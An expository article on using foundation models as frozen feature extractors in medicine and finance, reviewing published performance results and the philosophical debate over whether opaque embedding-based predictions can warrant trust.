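# Foundation models as feature extractors in healthcare and finance: opacity, reliability and interpretability

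## How a foundation model is used as a feature extractor in medicine and finance

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developers train once on broad data and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for more specific ones. The best-known examples produce text, but hospitals, device makers, banks and payment firms often use a foundation model as a feature extractor. They feed it a scan, a patient record or a payment history, then train a small model of their own on the list of numbers it outputs.

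A feature is any quantity that a predictive model takes as input. In an ordinary credit model, an analyst chooses each feature, such as income, account age or number of missed payments. Features from a foundation model don't have names like these, and a single one usually has no meaning that a doctor or loan officer would recognise. This leads to the worry that predictions built on them are unreliable, or at least that nobody should trust them. How far that worry is justified depends partly on how these pipelines work and how well they perform compared with older methods.

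### From input to prediction

A hospital usually uses a foundation model that someone else built, while a large payment firm may build its own. The common training method is self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels because the training task comes from the data itself. The developer hides part of each example and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well. The hidden part can be a word in a sentence, the next diagnosis code in a patient record, or the amount of a payment in a bank customer's history. To predict it well, the model has to carry a good deal of information about the rest of the example in its internal numbers, and later users take those numbers as features.

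The part of the model that turns an input into these numbers is the encoder. Its output for one input is the embedding. With x for the input and E for the encoder,

z = E(x)

where z is a list of d numbers. In the systems described below d runs from about two hundred to about fourteen hundred. "Frozen" means that E no longer changes: whoever uses the embeddings leaves every parameter of the encoder as the developer set it.

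The user then needs labelled examples, such as past patients with a note of who died, or past borrowers with a note of who defaulted. On their embeddings the user trains a head, the small model that makes the prediction that matters. The simplest head is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·z + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy embedding is z = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights w = (1.0, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.9. σ(−1.9) is about 0.13, so the predicted risk is 13%. Training finds the w and b that make the predicted probabilities fit the known outcomes (formally, that minimise −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 −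 p)] over the labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights). For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, this means finding 1,025 values, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. Some users prefer a small neural network or a set of decision trees as the head, but the encoder stays the same.

The same equation can also test what information an embedding contains. To find out whether embeddings of chest scans contain the patient's sex, for example, researchers can train a small model, called a diagnostic probe, to predict sex from z and measure its accuracy. If the probe is accurate, the embedding contains that information, but a head that predicts cancer may not use it. Probes have shown that embeddings of tissue images reveal which hospital an image came from. The terminology is somewhat inconsistent, since in many papers "linear probe" means any logistic regression on a frozen embedding,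 including those whose prediction is the goal.

### Fine-tuning, and training from scratch

Freezing the encoder is one choice among several. A user with more computing power can also adjust the encoder itself. The cheap way to do so is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is one of the encoder's weight matrices, LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction,

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and a rank r of 8, the correction has 16,384 adjustable numbers against 1,048,576 in W itself (arithmetic). LoRA lets the encoder bend towards the task, and it generally predicts better than a frozen encoder. But every task then has its own variant of the encoder, so a firm can no longer compute one embedding per customer, store it, and use it for everything.

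In the older approach, which uses no foundation model, analysts define named variables, such as the number of admissions last year or the ratio of debt to income, and train a model on those alone. Banks have traditionally used logistic regression. The stronger competitor to a foundation model is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Any claim that a foundation model performs better should rest on a comparison with a well-tuned gradient-boosting model. A second comparison, with a large neural network trained from scratch on the raw data of a single task, isolates what pretraining adds.

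### How to read the results

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It doesn't reflect how rare the positives are, so it can mislead when there are few of them.

If 200 of 10,000 loans default, a model that flags 80% of the defaulters and 10% of the other borrowers will flag 160 defaulters and 980 good borrowers. Its recall, the share of all defaulters that it finds, is 80%, but its precision, the share of flagged borrowers who default, is only 14%. If half of the borrowers had defaulted, the same two rates would have given a precision of 89% and the same AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve reflects this difference because it averages precision over all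 levels of recall. A useless model scores about the share of positives in the data, which is 0.02 in this example. For fraud or default, this area is often more informative than AUROC, though an improvement can look dramatic when it is quoted as a percentage gain on a low base.

Neither measure assesses calibration, which is whether borrowers with a predicted default risk of 5% default about 5% of the time. A model can rank borrowers by risk very well and still underestimate every borrower's risk.

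A head that does well on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data may do worse at hospitals with different scanners and patients. External validation tests the head on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. With a foundation model, that institution should also have supplied none of the encoder's pretraining data, but the encoder's developer may have used data from it.

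### Medicine

In pathology, a scanned slide is too large for an encoder to process whole, so software cuts it into small square tiles and the frozen encoder produces an embedding for each. A trainable pooling step, at its simplest a weighted average, combines these into one vector for the slide. A head then uses that vector to predict, for example, whether the tumour carries a certain mutation. Training requires labels only for whole slides, not for individual tiles. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 encoders used this way on 31 tasks, with 6,818 patients in 13 cohorts. For external validation, it used proprietary cohorts that no developer had used for pretraining. The two best encoders, CONCH and Virchow2, averaged an AUROC of 0.71. CONCH scored 0.77 on tissue morphology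 and 0.63 on prognosis. An AUROC of 0.63 means that when a patient who had the outcome is paired with one who did not, the model ranks the two in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

For CT scans, users may never run the encoder themselves. Google's CT Foundation runs in the cloud, where a hospital uploads a scan and gets back an embedding of 1,408 numbers. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (Schmitz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these embeddings to predict which of 2,327 patients with head and neck cancer would develop distant metastases within two years. A small neural network given the embeddings and some clinical facts reached an AUROC of 0.791. The same kind of network reached 0.772 with radiomics, which are hand-defined measurements of a tumour that a specialist has outlined, and 0.753 with image features trained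 from scratch. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a reference model that used only clinical facts such as age, tumour stage and smoking reached 0.771. All patients came from one cancer centre, so there was no external validation. The study also shows how far AUROC can diverge from average precision (a close relative of the precision-recall area), since the model with an AUROC of 0.791 had an average precision of 0.41, where chance would give about 0.17. The embeddings did save labour, because nobody had to outline the tumour, and the network trained on them had a few thousand trainable parameters instead of 97 million.

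Patient records are the third kind of input, and the one with the most detailed evidence on frozen embeddings. The encoder reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a public model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford Medicine patients and applied it at a children's hospital in Toronto and a Boston hospital with mostly intensive-care data. They froze the model, added a logistic-regression head, and predicted eight outcomes, including death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and dangerously low blood sodium. They compared this with gradient boosting on counts of the same kinds of codes, which they trained and tuned at each hospital.

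With all local training data, the frozen model had a slightly higher mean AUROC than gradient boosting (0.880 against 0.855 in Toronto and 0.828 against 0.807 in Boston), but neither difference was significant. On one task, predicting stays of a week or longer, gradient boosting did clearly better at both hospitals (0.866 against 0.815 in Toronto). The frozen model's probabilities were better calibrated, though.

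The results were different when Guo and colleagues cut the training set to between 2 and 1,024 labelled examples. Over that range, the frozen model's AUROC was on average 13% higher than that of gradient boosting. They also tried continued pretraining, in which the hospital resumes the self-supervised training on its own records, without labels, and then freezes the encoder again. This raised the average advantage to 19%, and the model then needed only 128 labelled examples, fewer than 1% of those available, to match gradient boosting trained on all of them. When trained with all the labels, it beat gradient boosting significantly at both hospitals.

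The figure of 128 needs some care because half of those examples were positive cases wherever enough existed. In Toronto, only 92 of 37,960 admissions involved very low sodium, so finding 64 of them works out to going through about 26,000 admissions. This takes no extra work when a laboratory system has already recorded the result, but a great deal when a doctor has to read each file. Guo and colleagues also tuned the heads on a full-size validation set, and they point out that continued pretraining takes computing equipment and staff that many hospitals lack. Still, it is striking that the transfer worked at all, because codes missing from the Stanford vocabulary dropped out, so the imported model processed about half as many events in Toronto as a model pretrained there.

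### Finance

Banks and payment firms hold enormous amounts of the data such models need, and several have built their own. The best documented is PRAGMA, from the financial-technology company Revolut, which Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues described in *PRAGMA* (April 2026). It was pretrained on 26 million user records from 111 countries, containing 24 billion events over 25 months, including card payments, transfers, trades, messages from the company and taps in the app.

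PRAGMA treats every event as a set of fields, each with a key (such as "channel"), a value (such as "email") and a time. Amounts go into percentile buckets, so the model receives a range such as "in the top tenth" instead of the exact figure. One encoder processes each event by itself, a second processes the customer's profile (plan, region, balance band, date of the first top-up), and a third combines the two into a representation of the customer's whole history. For pretraining, Revolut hid 15% of tokens at random, along with 10% of whole events and all values of 10% of the keys, and trained the model to reconstruct them. The model comes in three sizes, with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters and embeddings of 192, 512 and 1,024 numbers.

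Ostroukhov and colleagues then tested PRAGMA on six tasks, once with a linear head on the frozen embedding and once with LoRA. The tasks were to predict default within twelve months, fraud, which products a customer will take up, which payments recur, whether a customer will be profitable, and whether someone who abandoned a loan application will open a follow-up message. They compared PRAGMA on each task with the model Revolut had built for it.

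The PRAGMA paper reports only relative figures, because the absolute ones are commercially sensitive, and its headline figures are for LoRA. The frozen embedding's performance relative to the older models therefore has to be calculated. For credit scoring, the largest PRAGMA with LoRA has an area under the precision-recall curve 130.2% above the baseline and 10.3% above the frozen version. Dividing 2.302 by 1.103 gives 2.087, so the frozen embedding is about 109% above the baseline. The last column of the table is calculated the same way, assuming that the same LoRA model produced both published figures.

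| Task | Measure | LoRA against baseline (published) | Frozen embedding against baseline (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Precision-recall area | +130.2% | +109% |
| Credit scoring | AUROC | +12.4% | +11% |
| Opening a follow-up message | Precision-recall area | +79.4% | +16% |
| Fraud | Precision | +16.7% | −6% |
| Fraud | Recall | +64.7% | +45% |
| Product recommendation | Mean average precision | +40.5% | −16% |
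| Recurring payments | F1 (precision and recall combined) | +5.6% | +3% |
| Customer profitability | Precision-recall area | +1.8% | −1% |

The frozen embedding is much better than the old model for credit, clearly worse for recommendation, and about level for profitability. The minus sign for fraud may not mean the embedding is worse, because a model that finds 45% more of the fraud can usually give up some of that gain for higher precision by raising its threshold. The credit gain may also be smaller than it sounds. Revolut has not published the absolute values, so more than doubling the precision-recall area could mean going from 0.02 to over 0.04 or from 0.3 to over 0.6.

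In the same paper, Ostroukhov and colleagues also trained the middle-sized model's network from scratch on each task, without pretraining. On credit scoring, LoRA beat this network by 13% in area under the precision-recall curve and beat the frozen embedding by 20.4%. From these figures, we can calculate that the frozen embedding is about 6% behind the network trained from scratch. The same calculation puts it behind on all the other tasks. Much of the advance over Revolut's older credit model therefore comes from using raw event histories and a modern network, and doesn't require a foundation model. Pretraining helps, but with labels as plentiful as Revolut's, freezing the encoder loses that benefit.

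Two results from outside the six tasks show how much the fit between embedding and task matters. On a small dataset for choosing which message to send to people who had abandoned a loan application, the frozen embedding improved one standard measure by 163.7% and another by 10.8%. In detecting money laundering, it scored 47.1% below the production model on a measure that favours precision. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to PRAGMA's design. Laundering shows in the links between accounts, but PRAGMA encodes each customer separately, so no head could recover those links from the embedding.

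In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a comparable model for Visa to predict the next transaction on a card. They use it both directly and as a source of embeddings. Used directly, it raised the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. Its embeddings improved a recommendation model by 104% according to the paper's abstract and by 90% according to its introduction. Nubank, the Brazilian digital bank, has nuFormer, which also learns from sequences of transactions. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe a later network that combines nuFormer's embedding with the named, hand-made variables that the older model already used. The companies that sell or run these systems produced all of these numbers, on private data that outsiders cannot check.

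### Why users adopt it, and where the gains are doubtful

Medical users most often cite the scarcity of labels as their reason for using foundation models as feature extractors. The patient-record study supports this reason more than the pathology evidence does. When Neidlinger and colleagues cut the training cohorts to 300, 150 and 75 patients, performance declined with every encoder, which they consider a weakness of current pathology models. Users of an embedding do not have to train a model to recognize what tissue looks like, but they still have to collect enough cases to tell which patterns go with a rare mutation.

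For large firms, maintenance probably matters more. Yeh and colleagues write that Visa runs over a hundred machine-learning models. Each such model tends to have its own variables, data feeds and maintenance staff. Ostroukhov and colleagues present PRAGMA as a way to merge many high-maintenance models into one shared system. A firm could accept slightly worse predictions on some tasks in exchange for easier maintenance. Ostroukhov and colleagues do not state which of the six tasks, if any, have gone live, and they describe the frozen embedding mostly as a quick test before the more demanding LoRA run. In pathology, Neidlinger and colleagues report over a hundred approved tools in the United States and the European Union that predict directly from slides, and say that foundation models have been integral to such pipelines since 2022. They do not report how many of the approved tools contain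 a foundation model.

It is less clear whether pretraining helps when the data are an ordinary table of named variables, as in most lending. The leading candidate is TabPFN. Its developers generated millions of artificial tables from randomly drawn rules, hid some of the outcomes, and trained a network to fill them in from the remaining rows. A bank gives the network data D on its past borrowers and their outcomes, together with a new applicant's data x, and the network returns an estimate of p(y | x, D) in a single pass. Unlike with the pipelines above, the bank has no embedding to store and no head to train. The inputs also keep their names, so any opacity in TabPFN lies in how it combines them.

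*Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, an early abstract by De Vos, Baesens and colleagues, reported preliminary results on smaller datasets in which TabPFN did significantly better than the best alternatives. All five researchers also contributed to a much larger study, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), whose conclusions are more measured. It compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest version, TabPFN-3, came first with a mean AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, a tuned gradient-boosting model. The gain was larger for predicting the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default, with 54% of the variation explained against 49% across seven datasets. Performance varied between versions of TabPFN, and the original was among the weakest methods for predicting default.

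Dataset size matters here, as it did for patient records. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an AUROC of 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677. With 30,000 loans, the figures were 0.763 and 0.754. The small samples were taken from large datasets, so they are not quite the same as a naturally small portfolio, such as one of specialised corporate loans. All the tests used held-out parts of the same datasets, so they are not external validation.

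Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 predicted too low a default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, an error that AUROC cannot detect. Plain logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 percentage points. The error hardly matters to a lender who only wants to rank applicants, but it is serious for one that sets aside capital against expected defaults. However, banks commonly recalibrate their models in a separate step, and standard methods exist for this.

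## What is opaque in such a pipeline, and when that is a reason for distrust

A bank can compare predicted default rates with outcomes and correct a prediction that is too low, without knowing how the model works. Distrust of opaque models is mostly about faults that this comparison misses. How much opacity adds to the risk of missing a fault depends on what the user cannot see, which in these pipelines can be up to four different things.

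### Four kinds of opacity

The features in an embedding have no names. A loan officer who sees that two missed payments lowered an applicant's score can look up whether there were two. The officer can't check a value of 0.47 for the 312th number in an embedding this way, because that number doesn't record any particular fact about the applicant.

The computation is also too complex for a person to follow, and publishing every parameter would not change that. Even the smallest version of Revolut's PRAGMA has 10 million parameters. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) states the problem more precisely: if someone stops such a program partway, no human can explain what state it is in, how it got there or what it will do next.

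The pretraining data can also be opaque, because the developer may not disclose them. Alaa and Yu (2024), in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, write that users often have access to a medical foundation model only through an interface that returns its outputs, and don't know what data it was trained on or how the developer processed them. Alaa and Yu worry most about the many judgement calls behind such a model, which ordinary confidence intervals don't cover. For example, a 95% interval around an AUROC reflects chance variation in which patients were in the test set, but not how the result would have differed if the developer had cleaned the pretraining data in another reasonable way.

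Finally, the supplier may be able to change the model. Alaa and Yu describe proprietary medical models as software that developers continuously update. A hospital that submits the same scan in March and in June may get two different embeddings and not know why.

Every embedding has features without names and comes from a computation that nobody can follow. The other two problems, unknown training data and model changes outside the user's control, depend on who built the encoder and where it runs. Revolut, which built PRAGMA, knows what data it was trained on and decides when to change it. A hospital that downloads a public encoder has a copy that nobody else can alter, but it has to take the developer's word about the training data. If the hospital uses a cloud service instead, it relies on the supplier both for information about the data and for decisions about when the model changes.

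A model can also be secret without being complex. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS is a trade secret, but judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it.

A simple head removes none of these four kinds of opacity. Anyone can read all 1,025 numbers of a logistic regression on PRAGMA's largest embedding, but the full model that turns a payment history x into a risk is σ(w·E(x) + b), which still includes the encoder E. The weights apply to embedding values that have no names, and the head does not affect what E learned from or who can alter it. But if a supplier changes the encoder and the user notices, the user can retrain and retest a simple head in minutes.

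### Why the head's weights have no meaning of their own

In a traditional credit model, an analyst can look at the weight on missed payments and see which way it pushes the score. The weights on an embedding don't allow this, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. A rotation turns every point around the origin by the same angle and preserves all lengths. Written as a matrix R, it satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. Therefore

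(Rw)·(Rz) = wᵀRᵀRz = wᵀz = w·z

If we rotate the embedding and the weights together, every score stays the same.

If a patient's embedding is z = (2, 1) and the weights are w = (1, −1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The first number adds 2 and the second subtracts 1. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a), gives z = (−1, 2) and w = (1, 1). The score is still −1 + 2 = 1, but now the first number subtracts 1 and the second adds 2. The weight on the second number changes from negative to positive, although the patient and the prediction are the same.

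Training doesn't single out one version either. The fit to the labels depends on w only through w·z, and the usual L2 penalty on large weights is the sum of their squares, which a rotation preserves. So if w is the best fit to the original embeddings, Rw is the best fit to the rotated ones. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) calls a learning method rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when the training and test inputs are rotated together. According to the paper, neural networks with a fully connected first layer also qualify if gradient descent trains them from suitably random starting weights, so replacing logistic regression with a small network of this kind doesn't single out a version either.

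The same example shows why an unannounced change by a supplier matters. If the supplier switches to the rotated embedding and the hospital keeps its old weights, the score becomes 1×(−1) + (−1)×2 = −3 instead of 1. With b = 0, the predicted risk falls from 73% to 5%, even though both embeddings contain the same information.

The proof does not cover some common choices of penalty, scaling and head that make the fit depend on the encoder's axes. One is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero. The 90-degree rotation leaves this sum at 2, but a 45-degree rotation turns w into (1.41, 0) and reduces the sum to 1.41, while the sum of squares stays at 2 in both cases. The best fit under an L1 penalty therefore depends on which axes the encoder uses. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* shows that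 this can be an advantage, because with an L1 penalty the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Rescaling each dimension separately before fitting with an L2 penalty also makes the fit depend on the axes, as does using a head made of decision trees, which split on one number at a time.

None of this gives the axes a meaning. A head with an L1 penalty might use only 40 of the 1,024 numbers, but we still wouldn't know what those 40 represent. The proof doesn't rule out that individual dimensions mean something, though. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that a network's design singles out, which encourages features to align with them. Word embeddings have no such axes, and even in networks that do, features often don't align with them. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the axes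 of separately trained networks match each other more closely than chance would predict, while *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the choice of axes matters but that no single set is necessary for the same accuracy. Developers can also create privileged axes on purpose. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) studies a training method that aligns the axes with the training objective, but those axes need not match concepts a doctor would use. To learn what a dimension means, researchers have to experiment on the encoder, because the head's weights don't show it.

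The same algebra applies to named variables. An analyst could rotate income and debt into two mixtures and get identical predictions. Analysts generally keep the original axes because people know what income and debt are.

### Whether understanding the encoder would explain the heads

If many heads rest on one encoder, studying the encoder once may be enough to understand them all. This depends on what Bommasani and colleagues call the "one model–many models" question. A foundation model may use a limited set of general mechanisms for all its tasks, and describing those mechanisms would then explain its behaviour everywhere. Or it may work more like a collection of specialists, so that explaining one behaviour would help little in understanding another. Bommasani and colleagues think it unlikely, for instance, that the parameters GPT-3 used for arithmetic had much to do with those it used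 to translate English into French.

When the encoder is frozen, all tasks share the same model up to the embedding, and only the heads differ. Take two patients with embeddings (2, 1) and (3, 2). A head with weights (1, −1) scores both of them 1, while a head with weights (1, 1) scores them 3 and 5. Suppose researchers discover that the difference between these two embeddings reflects the patients' age. They still need each head's weights to conclude that the second head's score responds to that difference and the first head's doesn't. Understanding the encoder is therefore a large part of explaining any predictor built on it, but never the whole. Understanding the original encoder helps less after LoRA, which gives each task its own variant of the encoder, because a mechanism researchers found in the original may have changed.

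### The argument from opacity to distrust

Many objections to opaque models fit the following argument:

1. The pipeline is opaque.
2. Opacity hides errors.
3. Hidden errors cause harm in high-stakes use.
4. Therefore, high-stakes use needs interpretability.

Premise 1 is true in different ways for different people. A bank's engineers may know the pretraining data in detail while its loan officers know nothing about them. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites the suggestion that there are many black box problems, one for each group of people involved.

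Premise 2 is true of only some errors. Testing a model on cases with known outcomes shows how often it is wrong, however opaque it is. But testing misses errors on kinds of cases that are absent from the test data, and errors that go unnoticed because the test data have the same flaw as the training data. For example, a model that has learned to recognise a hospital's portable X-ray machine instead of a disease may do very well on other X-rays from that hospital.

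Mistakes in the input are another example. Rudin points out that COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, so if each has an error rate of 1%, more than half of all forms contain at least one mistake. If the errors are independent, the share is 73%, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs. A defendant can also see which of the three is wrong. An encoder may read thousands of events per customer, and nobody could tell from the embedding that one of them was an error.

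For premise 3, it matters whether anyone later discovers the error, and some decisions make that difficult or impossible. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical example in which a model correctly learns that doubtful scans from one postal district tend to mean serious cancer, because of a toxic factory there. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may continue to overestimate how serious these cancers are, and people from that district may have surgery they don't need. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, it is hard to show that it would never have caused trouble. Harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, since the doctor or older model that a new system replaces makes errors too, some of them just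 as hard to detect.

Besides these three premises, the conclusion requires that interpretability would expose the hidden errors, and that no other practical check would do so as well. Most of the philosophical debate is about these two additional premises.

### Interpretable models against tested ones

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use models that are understandable in themselves, such as short lists of if-then rules, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. On such data, she writes, complex methods such as deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than simple ones once the analyst has prepared the data well. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

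She also draws on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance, but interpreting the results let the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. She therefore suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

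Rudin's case is strongest for ordinary lending, where a table of meaningful variables already exists. Encoders are most attractive where there is no such table, as with tissue slides, or where making one discards a lot of information, as with sequences of card payments. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.

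Rudin's proposed rule also depends on what counts as equal performance. In the head and neck cancer study, adding embeddings to clinical facts raised AUROC by only 0.02. Under her rule, so small a gap in patients from a single centre would probably not justify the embeddings, provided the clinical model was simple enough to be interpretable. Revolut's frozen embedding roughly doubled the precision-recall area of the company's older credit model. If that figure holds up, her rule would allow the embedding.

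The best-known reply to demands for interpretability comes from the philosopher Alex John London, whose argument Hatherley and colleagues describe and then criticise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still unsure why it stabilises mood. London argues that, for patients, whether a treatment works matters more than whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate models put patients at risk. Convincing mechanisms can also support harmful practices. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

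Véliz and colleagues object to the comparison with drugs because aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Freezing the encoder removes part of this difference. If the head is fixed too, the pipeline keeps computing the same function unless the supplier replaces the encoder. But the factory example doesn't depend on any change in the model. A predictor relies on regularities in local populations, equipment and habits, which can change much faster than the human body's response to aspirin.

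A second problem with the comparison is that aspirin's effects on patients have been tested in randomised trials, whereas the three medical studies described earlier only measured how well models predicted the outcomes of past patients. London explains what sort of evidence could justify using an opaque pipeline, but doesn't provide that evidence.

### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma try to describe what such evidence would look like. They first argue that transparency can't provide it. Suppose a hospital uses a second program P to display the inner workings of an opaque algorithm A, perhaps as a heat map. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, but P is itself an algorithm whose workings she can't survey, so the question of trust has only moved from A to P. This is a good objection to explanations that a separate program produces after the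 fact, and Rudin makes a similar one. It doesn't apply to her own proposal, because a list of three rules needs no second program to explain it.

Their alternative is called computational reliabilism. Doctors are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Four indicators serve as evidence that it does:

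- verification and validation, which compare the outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* (2021) adds that the list can be extended and that different indicators support different degrees of trust.

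Véliz and colleagues noticed a tension in the original article, which states that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In their response, Durán and Jongsma maintain that nobody has to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

For embeddings, I-can't-follow-the-computation and I-don't-know-its-history turn out to be very different problems on this account.

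Validation and robustness checks work even on a function that nobody can follow, so unnamed features and a complex encoder don't weaken them as evidence of reliability. Undisclosed pretraining data weaken that evidence, because the user can't rule out that the encoder has already seen the test cases. The evidence is weaker still if the supplier can change the encoder, because last year's validation and track record may belong to a different model. A hospital therefore needs a version number and a description of the encoder's training data much more than it needs an explanation of how the encoder works.

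Even a reliable algorithm doesn't settle what doctors should do with its output. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups would be putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues add that a model that recommends treatments may contain such value judgements. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell what judgement the recommendation rests on about how much pain a longer life is worth. This is less of a problem for a head that only predicts an outcome, although someone still has to choose which outcome it predicts and at what risk to act.

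Hatherley and colleagues instead object that a more accurate system does not necessarily benefit patients more. Doctors may reject a system they don't understand even after seeing it perform well, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a better one they ignore. They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice. The argument is sound, but it shows only that this could happen. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve doctors' decisions in trials with clinicians.

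### When trust is warranted

Much of this debate confuses reliability, trust and warranted trust. A model's reliability is how often its outputs are right, or close enough, for a particular task in a given setting. Trust is the willingness of a doctor or lender to act on those outputs. Trust is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the model is reliable for the use in question, so trust based only on impressive marketing is unwarranted even if the model is reliable. Algorithm aversion is a lack of trust in a model that may be reliable. Véliz and colleagues warn of the opposite, automation complacency, in which people overestimate how reliable a system is.

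A hard case is an opaque model that has passed a randomised trial. Suppose a risk score comes from a frozen encoder and a head, and nobody can say what any number in the embedding means. Hospitals randomly assign 20,000 patients to two equal groups, and doctors see the score for only one group. Without the score, 500 of 10,000 patients die, and with it, 420 do. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.4.

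It seems to me unreasonable to withhold all trust here.

The trial tested the score together with the doctors who used it, so its result already reflects any aversion or complacency on their part and any gap between the score's accuracy and patients' outcomes. The result justifies believing that using this version of the model in similar hospitals reduces deaths on average.

A trial that finds fewer deaths overall with the score doesn't show that the score is right for a particular patient or that it helps every group. Suppose that 2% of the patients have a rare condition that the encoder represents badly, and that the score doubles their death rate from 5% to 10%. Among 200 such patients, there would be 10 deaths without the score and 20 with it. The overall result would still be 80 fewer deaths, and even a researcher who examined this group separately would find a difference just short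 of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An interpretable model might have revealed the problem, for example through a rule that makes no sense for those patients, and the researchers would then have known which group to study. Interpretability is therefore a useful supplement to the trial, but it couldn't replace it.

The trial's results also justify trust only under the trial's conditions. If the supplier updates the encoder, the hospital has evidence about a model it no longer uses. It then needs at least to compare the new version with the old one on the same patients, which it can do only if it knows about the update.

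Such a trial would be more awkward for a lender, because it has to lend to people to find out whether they repay. It would have to approve a random selection of the applicants its model would refuse, and accept the losses. Even a successful trial would not show why a particular applicant was refused, and US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons however accurate their model is.

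## The usual examples from medicine and finance

Warnings about opaque prediction tend to cite the same few cases. In medicine they are a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, chest X-ray models that recognised where an image came from, an algorithm that ranked patients by cost instead of illness, and a sepsis alert that performed poorly at an outside hospital. In finance the usual case is the Apple Card. Most of these cases are older than the term "foundation model", and in several, opacity did not cause the problem.

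### Predicting the wrong outcome

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that a smaller share of them died.

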